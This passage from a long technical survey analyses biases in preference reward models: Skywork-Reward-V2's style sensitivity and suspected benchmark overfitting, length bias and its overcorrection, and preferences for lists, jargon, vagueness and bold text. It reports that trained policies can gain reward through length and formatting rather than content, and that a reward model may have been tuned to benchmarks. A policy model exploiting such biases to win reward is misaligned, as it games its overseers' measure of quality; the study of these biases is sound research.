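By these estimates, the effect of style fell by a little under half between the 2024 model and the Llama-based V2 model, while the advantage from better content nearly tripled. So V2 is less sensitive to style but still responds to it, and much of its gain on Hard pairs comes from spotting errors better. The estimates are crude because they pool four domains in which the bias can differ and because the V2 accuracies fit the formula only loosely.

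Training on pairs that resemble RM-Bench could produce the same figures, because familiarity with such pairs would raise scores in all three conditions. RM-Bench has been public since October 2024. GPT-4o generated most of the benchmark's text, and Skywork also used it to help label its data.

To reduce overlap with benchmarks, Skywork removed every training pair that shared a 13-gram (a run of 13 consecutive words or word fragments) with the first prompt of any benchmark item, and it reports stricter checks after that. This filter catches copies but not paraphrases. It would also miss prompts too short to contain a 13-gram, unless the script handles them separately, and several of RM-Bench's harmless-but-alarming questions are probably that short.

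The highest scores are also a little hard to explain by judgment alone. When Skywork combined the verdicts of all the language models it had used as annotators, they averaged 89.0 on RM-Bench. The Llama-based V2 model scored 92.8, and the 40M variant scored 96.0. A reward model can outscore its annotators if training averages out their errors, and V2 also learned from people. But a model that judged substance perfectly would be marked wrong on RM-Bench's mislabelled items, so a score of 96.0 means either that such items are rare or that the model has learned to match the benchmark's labels.

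A new, private test set would help settle the matter. Someone could build it by planting new errors in answers to unpublished prompts and writing each answer in RM-Bench's three styles. If V2 still showed a small gap and high Normal accuracy on this set, resistance to style would be the better explanation.

### Zhilin Wang's critique

Zhilin Wang, an NVIDIA researcher and first author of its HelpSteer2 dataset, doubted the results within days of their release. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), he argued that a benchmark with public test items can no longer show which reward models are good when developers keep their training data private. Wang had a competing interest, since NVIDIA develops reward models, including some that V2 outscored. But anyone can check his argument.

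He was suspicious for several reasons. Skywork had released its 2024 training data but not the V2 data. V2 also made large gains on every benchmark, although some of them barely correlate with one another. And the version of the paper he read included no test of whether V2 helps train a better policy.

Since he couldn't inspect the data, Zhilin Wang looked for signs of overfitting in JudgeBench, another benchmark Skywork had used. Its 154 knowledge questions end with an odd instruction to repeat the answer's letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He deleted the instruction from the questions and the repeated letters from the responses. Each response still stated its answer, so a reward model that judged the answer should have scored about the same.

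| Model | Original | After deletion | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Skywork 8B, v0.1 (2024) | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Skywork 8B, v0.2 (2024) | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The 40M variant lost 21 of the 154 questions and fell below the ordinary version, which lost seven. Wang concluded that the variant was overfitted to this part of JudgeBench and had "possibly (but not definitively)" gained from contamination. This is good evidence against the 40M variant, though the set of questions is small. The ordinary Llama version had the smallest drop of all five models, so the test gives no particular reason to distrust its 92.8 on RM-Bench. The test does not directly measure the effect of style.

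Wang's wider concern was that developers who publish their data expose themselves to scrutiny, while those who don't can tune to the benchmarks with little risk of being caught. He compared this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and sellers of good cars eventually leave. He proposed that leaderboards state how open each model is, that some benchmarks keep their items private, and that the field agree on a standard test in which reward models train a common policy.

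Skywork's experiments with uncurated data are the best evidence against the idea that leaked benchmark items explain the scores. If the public pool had contained enough leaked items to do so, training on it without curation should have raised the scores too, but it hardly did. Liu and colleagues also added policy-training results and a test on private human judgments, in which the Llama-based V2 model agreed with people 81.2 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 74.3 per cent. The abstract of the conference version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, cites strong downstream performance.

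This reply weakens the case for simple leakage, but not Wang's suggestion that Skywork selected data in a way that suited the benchmarks. A team that sees benchmark scores while refining its pipeline can fit the pipeline to the benchmarks without copying any of their items. The private human test can't settle this for outsiders, because Skywork chose and holds the test set.

### The same data on different base models

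Zhilin Wang also pointed to a difference between base models, saying that Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen3-8B by 13.4 points on RM-Bench with identical data. But that figure uses the 40M variant of the Llama model, which was trained on 14 million extra pairs. On the same 26 million pairs the gap is 10.2 points, which is still large for two models of the same size. By the rough calculation above, style affects the two about equally, at 0.39 and 0.44, and the Llama model's advantage is mostly in content.

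Llama 3.1 8B also looks unusual beside other base models. Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 86.1 when Skywork trained it on the same curated data, and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-7B scored 79.6. Being a Llama model doesn't fully explain this, since the 3B Llama model scored 81.1, almost the same as the 4B Qwen3 model at 81.6. Moving to the 8B model added 11.7 points for Llama and only 1.0 for Qwen3.

One possible cause is that Llama 3.1 8B had already seen some of the test material. Nathan Lambert of the RewardBench team thought Meta had probably trained on some of the RewardBench prompts that turned up in the Llama-written Magpie data. Larger models memorise more, so this could fit the jump at 8B, but his remark was about RewardBench, and there is no comparable evidence for RM-Bench.

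The curation loop may also have favoured Llama. Skywork chose new pairs based on the mistakes of its current reward model, and the preliminary model it reports on was built on Llama 3.1 8B. If the loop used that base throughout, the data would target a Llama model's weaknesses, and a Qwen3 model with different weaknesses would gain less. Running the loop again with Qwen3-8B would test this.

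## Length: from favouring long answers to penalising them

On RM-Bench, Skywork's V2 reward models are less influenced by style than their predecessors. But a 2026 audit found that they were more likely to score a wrong solution above a correct one when the correct one became longer. Reward models from a few years earlier instead favoured longer answers.

### How length becomes a shortcut

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied where the older bias comes from. They trained reward models based on Llama-7B on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, and people chose the preferred ones. Stack contains answers from technical forums, and the answer with more upvotes is preferred. RLCD is synthetic. A language model wrote one response to a prompt that asked for a helpful answer and another to a prompt that asked for an unhelpful one,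 so no judge was needed to label the preferred response. They then collected eight responses to each prompt and calculated the correlation between the responses' lengths and scores.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer response won | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70.0% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80.0% | 0.67 |

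The preference data favour longer responses only slightly, but reward models' scores follow length closely. On WebGPT, always choosing the longer response does only about six points worse than using the trained reward model. A bias of this size in the data is probably common, since *RRM* (2024) reports that the chosen response was longer in about 60 per cent of the pairs in its ordinary training data.

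To see how a slight preference for length produces a strong bias, Singhal and colleagues tracked the score difference on every training pair over several passes through the data. On most pairs it stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned little from them. The pairs with large differences were mostly ones in which the longer response had won. When the reward model scored the wrong response much higher, that response was also usually the longer one. Length is easier to detect than a factual error, so a modest number of easy pairs can shape the scores on all the others.

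To reduce the length bias, the team balanced the data by dropping pairs until the longer response won as often as it lost at every size of length difference. On WebGPT the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On Stack the correlation fell to −0.09 and accuracy to 61.9 per cent. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 even though the data no longer favoured long responses. Some of the lost accuracy may come from having fewer pairs to train on.

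Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with a reward that depended only on how close a response came to a target length. These policies beat the starting model in 56, 59 and 64 per cent of simulated comparisons on the three datasets, compared with 58, 58 and 63 per cent for policies trained with the real reward models. The researchers warn that the language models judging these comparisons may themselves favour length. The result still suggests that much of the apparent benefit of these reward models came from longer answers.

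### When a longer answer deserves a higher score

Some questions call for long answers. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) split WebGPT's pairs into length-sensitive and length-neutral groups. A request to explain something as if to a five-year-old is length-sensitive because it usually needs detail, while a question about what makes garlic spicy is length-neutral because it needs only a sentence or two.

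An ordinary reward model chose the wrong response in 19.5 per cent of the length-sensitive pairs and 64.2 per cent of the length-neutral ones. Balancing the data cut errors on the length-neutral pairs to 37.2 per cent but raised them to 44.3 per cent on the length-sensitive pairs, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2 to 59.1 per cent. ODIN, a method that gives length and quality separate outputs, had much the same effect. Both methods acted as a flat penalty on length, which reduced errors where length is irrelevant but increased them where it matters.

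Bu and colleagues sorted the questions by the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, not by reading the questions. A pair in which padding swayed the annotator could therefore end up in the length-sensitive group, where a reward model that ignored the padding would be counted as failing.

The strongest case for rewarding length comes from tasks such as reports and essays. In *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), most responses are between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens long, and short texts are more common among the rejected ones. The paper argues that this need not be a verbosity bias, because these tasks require detail. The chosen texts also come more often from large proprietary models, so some of the difference may reflect better writing by those models.

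Task type matters just as much in the original RewardBench. Lambert and colleagues knew about length bias and designed the benchmark so that chosen responses would be about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. *Foundational Autoraters* (2024) checked how often the chosen response is the longer one.

| RewardBench category | Pairs that favour the longer response |
|---|---|
| Chat | 79.1% |
| Safety | 41.9% |
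| Coding | 35.7% |
| Chat Hard | 29.6% |
| Math | 6.5% |

A program that always picked the shorter response would get about 93 per cent of the math pairs right and fail most of the Chat pairs. A benchmark like this can't show that a reward model is neutral about length, and developers can even benefit if their models give higher scores to short math solutions.

### The test on school mathematics

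Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and three colleagues at Stanford University presented the 2026 audit, *One Bias After Another*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They tested for five biases: for or against longer answers, against hedged answers, for answers in particular positions in a list, for agreement with the user, and for the writing style of particular language models. Most of their tests use questions with checkable answers, from school arithmetic to graduate-level exams. They chose question sets on which current reward models do well but still make mistakes, so that a bias could raise or lower their accuracy.

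The study covers five reward models. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. They share a training pipeline, so differences between them should mostly come from the base model. The other two are the Allen Institute's Llama-3.1-8B model from the RewardBench 2 experiments and OpenAssistant's much older DeBERTa model. The study includes none of InternLM's reward models.

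The length test on GSM8K, which produced the DeBERTa result described earlier, has four steps:

1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempts each problem 100 times.
2. The researchers check the answers and draw one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184.
3. The same chat model writes the verbose version of the correct solution, with instructions to detail each step and add context. These versions average 477 words.
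4. The reward model scores all three texts. The researchers count how often each correct version beats the incorrect solution.

The incorrect solution is the same in both comparisons, so any change in the win rate comes from the rewriting. Fein and colleagues hold that extra words should not let a wrong answer beat a right one, but reward models may otherwise take length into account.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer wins | Verbose correct answer wins | Gap in points |
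|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |

DeBERTa, whose training data included WebGPT's comparisons, favours long answers, the bias Singhal and colleagues described. The four newer models all lose accuracy when the correct answer gets longer. With the V2 model based on Qwen3-8B, the wrong solution scored higher than the concise correct answer 15.1 per cent of the time and higher than the verbose one 29.0 per cent of the time, so switching from the concise to the verbose version turned a win for the correct answer into a loss on at least 13.9 per cent of problems. The accuracy of the Allen Institute's model fell to within a few percentage points of chance.

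The Llama-based V2 model leads the group on RewardBench 2, yet it had the lowest concise accuracy of the four newer models, below a model with 0.6 billion parameters. This may be because Llama 3.1 8B wrote the solutions, and a reward model with the same base may miss mistakes its base would make. But the Allen Institute's model also has that base, and it scored 81.2 per cent.

### What overcorrection means

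Fein and colleagues describe the newer models as overcorrected, meaning that a bias towards length has turned into a bias against it. A simplified model shows how this can happen. Let L be a response's length, c the value of its content, q the value that each extra word really adds for the question at hand, and s the undeserved bonus that a biased reward model gives per word:

true quality = c + q·L

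score = c + (q + s)·L

If length bias adds s·L to the score of a response of length L, a correction that subtracts a·L leaves an error of (s − a)·L. The correction removes the bias when a equals s, but when a is larger, the reward model scores long responses too low.

This can happen in two ways. A developer may overestimate s and choose too strong a penalty, or may remove the whole association between length and score, q as well as s, as happened with the length-sensitive questions in the tests by Bu and colleagues. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A developer can fix too strong a penalty by scaling it down, but scaling usually won't help once the correction has removed something informative. Lamparth and colleagues also use the term more narrowly, for a correction that makes the trained policy worse without pushing it towards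 some other irrelevant feature.

On the GSM8K problems, extra words add nothing to correctness, so q is about zero. On average, the verbose correct answer is 293 words longer than the wrong one, and the concise correct answer is 13 words shorter. Over 293 words, even a small penalty per word adds up, and it changes the result wherever the correct answer scores only slightly higher on content.

### Positive correlations on RewardBench 2

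Another result in the same paper seems to contradict the school-math test. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues found a positive correlation between score and length for every reward model, including those that penalise verbose solutions. They also measured the correlation within each prompt, using 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, on GSM8K and the open-ended questions of AlpacaEval.

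| Reward model | RewardBench 2, all prompts together | AlpacaEval, within a prompt | GSM8K, within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| V2, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| V2, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Allen Institute, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |

The first column pools responses to different prompts, which can reverse the relation between length and score found within each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores a 10-word answer to a factual question 2 and a 20-word answer 1. For an essay prompt, it scores a 300-word response 8 and a 400-word response 7. The shorter response scores higher for each prompt, but across all four responses, longer ones tend to score higher, and the rank correlation between length and score is 0.6.

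The gap between the two prompts' scores in this example has no meaning, because the training loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. If prompts that call for long answers happen to get higher scores overall, the pooled correlation between length and score rises, even though the ranking of responses to each prompt stays the same.

Response quality also varies in RewardBench 2. A longer response may be more complete or accurate, in which case a good reward model should score it higher. The GSM8K test changes the length while keeping the question and the correctness of the answer the same, so neither can explain a difference in score.

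Fein and colleagues calculated the correlation between length and score on the AlpacaEval responses, both pooled across prompts and within prompts. Averaged over the five reward models and ignoring the sign, the pooled correlation was 0.316 and the within-prompt correlation 0.10. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set, reports a similar contrast. Length and score had a correlation of 0.31 across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each, but the longest candidate got the top score for 30.8 per cent of the prompts, against 20 per cent by chance, and the chosen answers were only 7.5 per cent longer than the rejected ones.

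A developer who relies on the pooled correlation between length and score can overcorrect. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usual score at each length across many prompts and subtracts it. When Fein and colleagues applied this method to their five models, the pooled correlation on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but the within-prompt correlation for the V2 model based on Qwen3-0.6B went from 0.088 to −0.228.

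### How far the school-math result holds

The GSM8K results may not apply to other uses. On AlpacaEval's open-ended questions, all three V2 models tended to score longer responses to the same prompt slightly higher. Only the Allen Institute's model tended to score them lower, with a within-prompt correlation of −0.061 between length and score. These results give no evidence that the V2 models penalise length in ordinary chat.

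Even on GSM8K, the correlations for the newer models were close to zero. The penalty appeared when solutions were rewritten to nearly three times their length, but not across the lengths that a chat model produces unprompted. It may apply only to very long solutions, or the reward models may be reacting to the padding that the rewriting prompt asked for. The near-zero correlations don't rule out a general penalty, because the 64 samples mix correct and incorrect solutions. If the correct ones tend to be longer, their better content could offset a length penalty.

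Fein and colleagues checked each solution's answer before Llama 3.1 8B rewrote it, but they describe no check afterwards. Llama 3.1 8B makes mistakes on these problems, so it may have introduced some while adding context. If a reward model correctly gave a lower score to a rewrite with a mistake, the test would count that as bias.

A rough calculation assumes that a sound rewrite wins as often as the concise solution and a broken one wins half the time. To explain the gap, 30 per cent of the rewrites would then have to be broken for the Llama-based V2 model, 40 per cent for the V2 model based on Qwen3-8B and 80 per cent for the Allen Institute's model. If every broken rewrite lost, the figures would be 10, 16 and 31 per cent. Errors could therefore account for much of the gap for the Llama-based model, which is the smallest, but they are unlikely to explain the Allen Institute model's, which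 is the largest. Fein and colleagues' correction, which removes the internal signal that separates verbose from concise solutions, supports this reading. It recovered most of the lost accuracy for the Allen Institute's model and the Qwen-based one, but only 2.1 of the 7.5 points for the Llama-based one.

The test also has no verbose wrong answer, so it measures the harm a length penalty does when the correct answer is long but not the benefit when the wrong answer is long. RM-Bench measures both. A control rewrite of the same length as the original would also have separated the effect of extra words from the effect of rewriting.

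### Curation as a possible cause

Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to training data. They write that the newer models learned from datasets curated to eliminate a preference for verbose responses, and that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. This is plausible, because balancing by length pushed the correlation slightly below zero for Singhal and colleagues on two of their three datasets, and for Bu and colleagues on WebGPT. But it remains a hypothesis, because Fein and colleagues did not compare reward models trained with and without the curation.

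It also fits poorly with the curation Liu and colleagues describe for V2, which never balances length. If curation caused the penalty, it probably did so as a side effect. Most of the human-checked pairs in V2 have an objective answer, and in math and code the shorter solution may often be the correct one, as it is in RewardBench. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour short solutions. Testing this would require the V2 training data.

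The base model also affects the size of the penalty. Trained on the same curated data, the V2 model based on Qwen3-8B lost 13.9 points on verbose solutions, and the one based on Llama 3.1 8B lost 7.5. The Allen Institute's model, also based on Llama 3.1 8B but trained on different data, lost 25.0.

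## Lists, markdown, jargon and familiar model styles

RM-Bench's markdown answers are longer than its plain ones, so its results can't separate a preference for formatting from a preference for length. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to change one feature at a time and asked people to judge the same pairs. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user.

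The audit covers two reward models from Skywork, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, and two from researchers outside Skywork, GRM-Llama3.2-3B and GRM-gemma2-2B. All four were trained on v0.2 of Skywork's 2024 data collection, so they are not independent cases. The results also don't carry over directly to InternLM's models or to Skywork-Reward-V2, which had different training data.

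### Rewriting twice to isolate a feature

A test for list bias can compare an answer with a version that a language model has rewritten as a list, but the rewrite also changes other things, such as word choice and tone. If a reward model gives higher scores to GPT-4o's phrasing, any answer GPT-4o rewrites may score higher, whether or not it contains a list.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used a method called RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites the answer twice:

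1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to amplify the feature, for example by making it more structured.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the result again, this time to remove the feature.
4. The reward model scores the texts from steps 2 and 3. The original answer plays no further part.

Let c be the score of the original answer, t the effect of the feature and e the side effect of being rewritten by GPT-4o. Comparing the first rewrite with the original gives (c + t + e) − c = t + e. Comparing the two rewrites gives (c + t + e) − (c + e) = t, but only if the side effect is the same in both.

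The two versions of a response may sometimes differ in more than the feature being tested. For jargon, the first instruction asks for terminology that suits a technically proficient reader, and the second asks for language that a non-expert can easily follow, so the versions differ in their intended reader as well as their vocabulary. For lists, the second instruction in the paper's appendix is a copy of the one for removing flattery. This is probably a misprint, because if GPT-4o had followed it, both versions would have kept their lists, and the reward models would have been unlikely to favour one as strongly as they did.

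Each feature has 100 questions. For length, lists and jargon, the team took single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For vagueness, it used 78 research questions about natural language processing from the KIWI dataset and generated 22 similar ones, because a vague answer to a scientific question is clearly a fault.

Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority vote became the human preference. Most judges were paid participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. The vagueness questions needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those pairs. They knew what the test was for, which makes their labels somewhat less trustworthy.

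### Skew and miscalibration

Let Δs be the score of the amplified version minus the score of the other version. The function I(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and N is the number of pairs. The paper uses two measures:

skew = (1/N) · Σ I(Δs > 0)

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ | I(Δs > 0) − I(people prefer the amplified version) |

Skew is how often the reward model gives the amplified version the higher score. Miscalibration is how often the version it scores higher is not the one most people chose. The ideal skew is the rate at which people choose the amplified version, not 50 per cent, because some features improve an answer.

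In one pair from the vagueness test, both answers address how researchers have studied clarification questions, which a chatbot asks when a request is ambiguous. The more specific answer, written in prose, describes the shift to transformer models such as BERT and GPT, explains that developers can fine-tune them on dialogues with built-in ambiguities, and mentions work on recognising what kind of clarification is needed. The vague answer has eight headings, including data utilisation, diverse applications and ongoing challenges, with little detail under any of them.

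The human majority chose the specific answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. The first indicator is therefore 1 and the second is 0, so the pair adds one hundredth to both skew and miscalibration. If the majority had also chosen the vague answer, the pair would have added only to skew.

The two answers in this pair also differ in structure, since only the vague one has headings. GPT-4o wrote it under an instruction to touch briefly on many aspects of the topic, which invites a list. Some of the measured preference for vagueness may therefore be a preference for headings.

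### Lists, jargon and vagueness compared with human judgments

The table shows averages over the four reward models. For comparison, the last column gives the share of pairs on which reward models and people would disagree if their choices were independent. This share is s(1 − h) + (1 − s)h, where reward models choose the amplified version at rate s and people choose it at rate h.

| Amplified feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | Miscalibration | Miscalibration if choices were unrelated |
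|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% | about 19% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% | 53% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% | 49% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | over 50% | – |

The 89.5 per cent very probably refers to the reward models. The paper's introduction doesn't specify which models the figure covers, and the study also tested three commercial chat models as judges, but the introduction quotes it beside the 60.1 per cent for length, which the appendix gives as the reward models' figure. The limit for length follows from the average miscalibration over all five features, 39.4 per cent. For the fifth feature, agreement with the user, the reward models had a lower skew than people.

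People liked lists about as much as the reward models did, so by this test a strong preference for lists is not an error. But the low miscalibration is weaker evidence than it looks, because when both choose the list nine times out of ten, they will agree on most pairs even if their choices don't depend on the question. A program that always chose the list would have disagreed with people on about 10.5 per cent of pairs, roughly as often as the reward models did. The reward models matched people's general preference for lists, but there is no evidence that they predicted when people preferred prose.

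The questions were also short, and the judges saw both versions side by side. Readers may like lists less in an essay or a conversation about a personal problem.

On average, the reward models had no preference for jargon, but they didn't share people's dislike of it. In one of the paper's examples, the plain answer says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, and the jargon version uses the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". People chose the jargon version of an answer about one time in five, and the reward models chose it about half the time. The models' choices agreed with people's no more often than unrelated choices would, whereas a program that always chose the plain version would have been wrong on only 20.9 per cent of pairs.

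The judges were not specialists, and an expert might prefer the technical version for some questions. But a developer scoring answers to one-sentence questions from a public website would usually want answers that a general reader can follow.

Vagueness is the clearer case of a wrong preference, since the reward models chose the vague version more than half the time. But the evidence has the two weaknesses already described: the added headings and the judges who had designed the study.

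Human judges also disagreed among themselves. The paper's agreement rate counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, leaving out ties and fully split votes. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75 per cent, because they would be unanimous a quarter of the time. The actual rates were 85.7 per cent for vagueness, 80.7 for lists, 77.3 for jargon and 71.9 for length. Individual votes for a tie may have lowered these rates a little. The majority vote on any single length pair is close to arbitrary, although people as a group clearly preferred the shorter answer. Part of the miscalibration for length is therefore noise in the human labels.

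### Who chose the winners in the training data

To find out where the preferences come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two responses contained a list, it was the chosen response 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. A reward model could learn from this imbalance to treat lists as a sign of quality.

The paper attributes these choices to human annotators, but the reward model ArmoRM made most of them. According to counts published by Liu and colleagues at Skywork, ArmoRM labelled about 71 per cent of v0.2. If the 2,500 pairs were a random sample, ArmoRM labelled about 1,770 of them and people about 450. The 65.5 per cent therefore mostly reflects one reward model's choices, and it can't show how often people would have chosen the list.

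Bharadwaj and colleagues note that jargon was associated with being chosen in the training data, while the people in their own study rejected it. They suggest that jargon stands out more when it is the only difference between two answers. A simpler explanation is that a machine labelled most of the training pairs, while people judged the new ones. Human labels on the same 2,500 pairs would show which explanation is right.

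The jargon imbalance is small. A 54.4 per cent split differs reliably from an even one only with about 500 or more such pairs. It is also fairly close to the reward models' behaviour, since they chose jargon about half the time. The training labels seem to have contained little of the dislike of jargon that people showed.

Some of the list imbalance may also be justified. A few prompts ask for a list, and a response that supplies one should win. GPT-4o labelled whether each prompt asked for one, but the 65.5 per cent figure covers all pairs. Half of the ArmoRM-labelled pairs in Skywork's original collection are math problems, where numbered steps can make a solution easier to follow.

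The paper also compares how strongly the five features predict preferences, by correlating the difference in each feature between the two responses in a pair with which response won. On the rewritten pairs, the mean correlation was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. The human judgments in this comparison come from actual people, namely the paid participants and the authors.

On average, the features made the reward model more likely to prefer a response and people less likely to prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but that compares only the sizes of the effects and ignores their direction, which is the more important difference.

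The averages also hide large differences between features. For a feature that is either present or absent, with the two versions shown in balanced order, the correlation is 2 × skew − 1. People's choices would then give about +0.79 for lists and −0.58 for jargon, so an average of −0.12 doesn't mean people were nearly indifferent. The abstract attributes the +0.36 to "a strong reward model", so that figure may describe only one of the four models.

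### Bold text, emojis and exclamation marks

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested formatting more directly in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected responses from seven chat models to Chatbot Arena prompts and selected those with a given feature, such as bold text. They then removed the feature from each response to make 200 pairs per feature that were otherwise identical. An unbiased judge should choose the formatted version about half the time.

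The study included ArmoRM and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, but none of the Skywork-Reward models. Skywork-Critic is a judge from the same company that reads two responses and picks the better one instead of scoring each. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model chose the formatted version, with ties counted as half.

| Model | Bold text | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
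| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 |
| FsfairX, 8B | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM, 8B | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 |

Bold text was the only feature that all five models strongly favoured. Preferences for the other features varied by model. For example, Skywork-Critic almost always chose the version with emojis, while FsfairX, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, nearly always chose the version without them.

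ArmoRM's results complicate the explanation for Skywork's list preference. ArmoRM was neutral about lists in themselves, choosing the list version 50.5 per cent of the time, but lists won 65.5 per cent of the time in data that it mostly labelled. Bold text may explain the difference, because chat models often bold the first words of each list item and ArmoRM almost always favoured bold text. The data are public, so one could test this by counting how many of the pairs that differ in lists also differ in bold text.

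Another possible source is OffsetBias, which makes up about a tenth of Skywork's collection and was meant to stop reward models from mistaking form for quality. When its developers fine-tuned FsfairX on it to produce OffsetBias-RM, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5 to 77.5 per cent, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5 to 84. OffsetBias may also have strengthened the preference for lists in Skywork's models, though it was a much smaller part of their training.

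Zhang and colleagues also measured how little data it takes to create such a preference. They took UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed the samples containing the feature they were testing. They then added pairs in which the formatted version of a response was preferred to its unformatted copy, and trained reward models based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chose bold text | Chose lists |
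|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The starting dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14 per cent is about 100 pairs or fewer. Adding them raised the preference for lists by 20 points. So few pairs are enough because the two responses in each added pair are identical except for the formatting, so the reward model can lower the Bradley-Terry loss on that pair only by giving the formatting a higher score. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways at once, and the model learns less about any single feature from each one. The experiment shows that a reward model picks up a formatting preference easily, but 100 ordinary pairs in which the list happens to win would have a much weaker effect.

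People have similar but weaker preferences. In about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, 38.8 per cent of winning responses contained a list, against 31.7 per cent of losing ones, and 7.6 per cent of winning responses contained bold text, against 4.5 per cent of losing ones. In AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, 42.8 per cent of winning responses used bold text, against 16.8 per cent of losing ones. These figures are not adjusted for content quality, and stronger chat models may use more markdown, so some of the difference probably reflects better content.

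Formatting can also reverse a judgment about content. In one example, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about a building's shadow and preferred the one with more careful notation. When Zhang and colleagues put parts of the other solution in bold, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. The labels in OffsetBias came from GPT-4's judgments, so its preferences could also have entered Skywork's training data.

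RewardBench scores would barely reflect these biases. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs in which only one response uses bold text make up less than 2 per cent of every section. A reward model can therefore rank at the top despite a near-total preference for bold text.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) split RewardBench by formatting in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*. Their models included GRM-gemma2-2B, which Bharadwaj and colleagues also audited. It was right on 94.3 per cent of pairs when the chosen response had more exclamation marks than the rejected one, and on 85.6 per cent when the chosen response had fewer. For bold text, its accuracy was lower when the chosen response had more (94.0 per cent) than when the chosen response had less (100 per cent).

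The bold result means very little. On the pairs where the chosen response had less bold text, all three models in the study scored either 100 or 66.67 per cent, which suggests there were only three such pairs. The exclamation-mark figures fit groups of 141 and 97 pairs, so the gap of nearly nine points is about twice its standard error. But the punctuation may not have caused this gap. A 70-billion-parameter reward model that led RewardBench also did seven points worse on the second group, so those pairs may be harder.

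Shinoda and colleagues also ran GRM-gemma2-2B on RM-Bench, where it scored 86.7 on Easy, 71.5 on Normal and 45.7 on Hard. Skywork's 2024 8B model scored within about three points of it at all three levels. The two models' style preference could come partly from their shared training data, although they also use the same kind of loss.

### Sensitivity to particular models' writing

Language models have habits of phrasing that, unlike headings and emojis, can't simply be counted. A reward model trained on text from a few language models might favor any text that sounds like them. Fein and colleagues tested for this in *One Bias After Another*, using the probabilities that language models assign to a text.

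They first measured how likely a response y to a prompt x is under a language model m:

s_m = (1 / bytes in y) · Σ log P_m(next token of y, given x and the earlier tokens)

Dividing by bytes instead of tokens makes models that split text differently comparable. A high s_m doesn't yet mean that a text has the style of model m, because plain, predictable text is likely under every model. The researchers therefore subtracted the median value for the other models in a panel:

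Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

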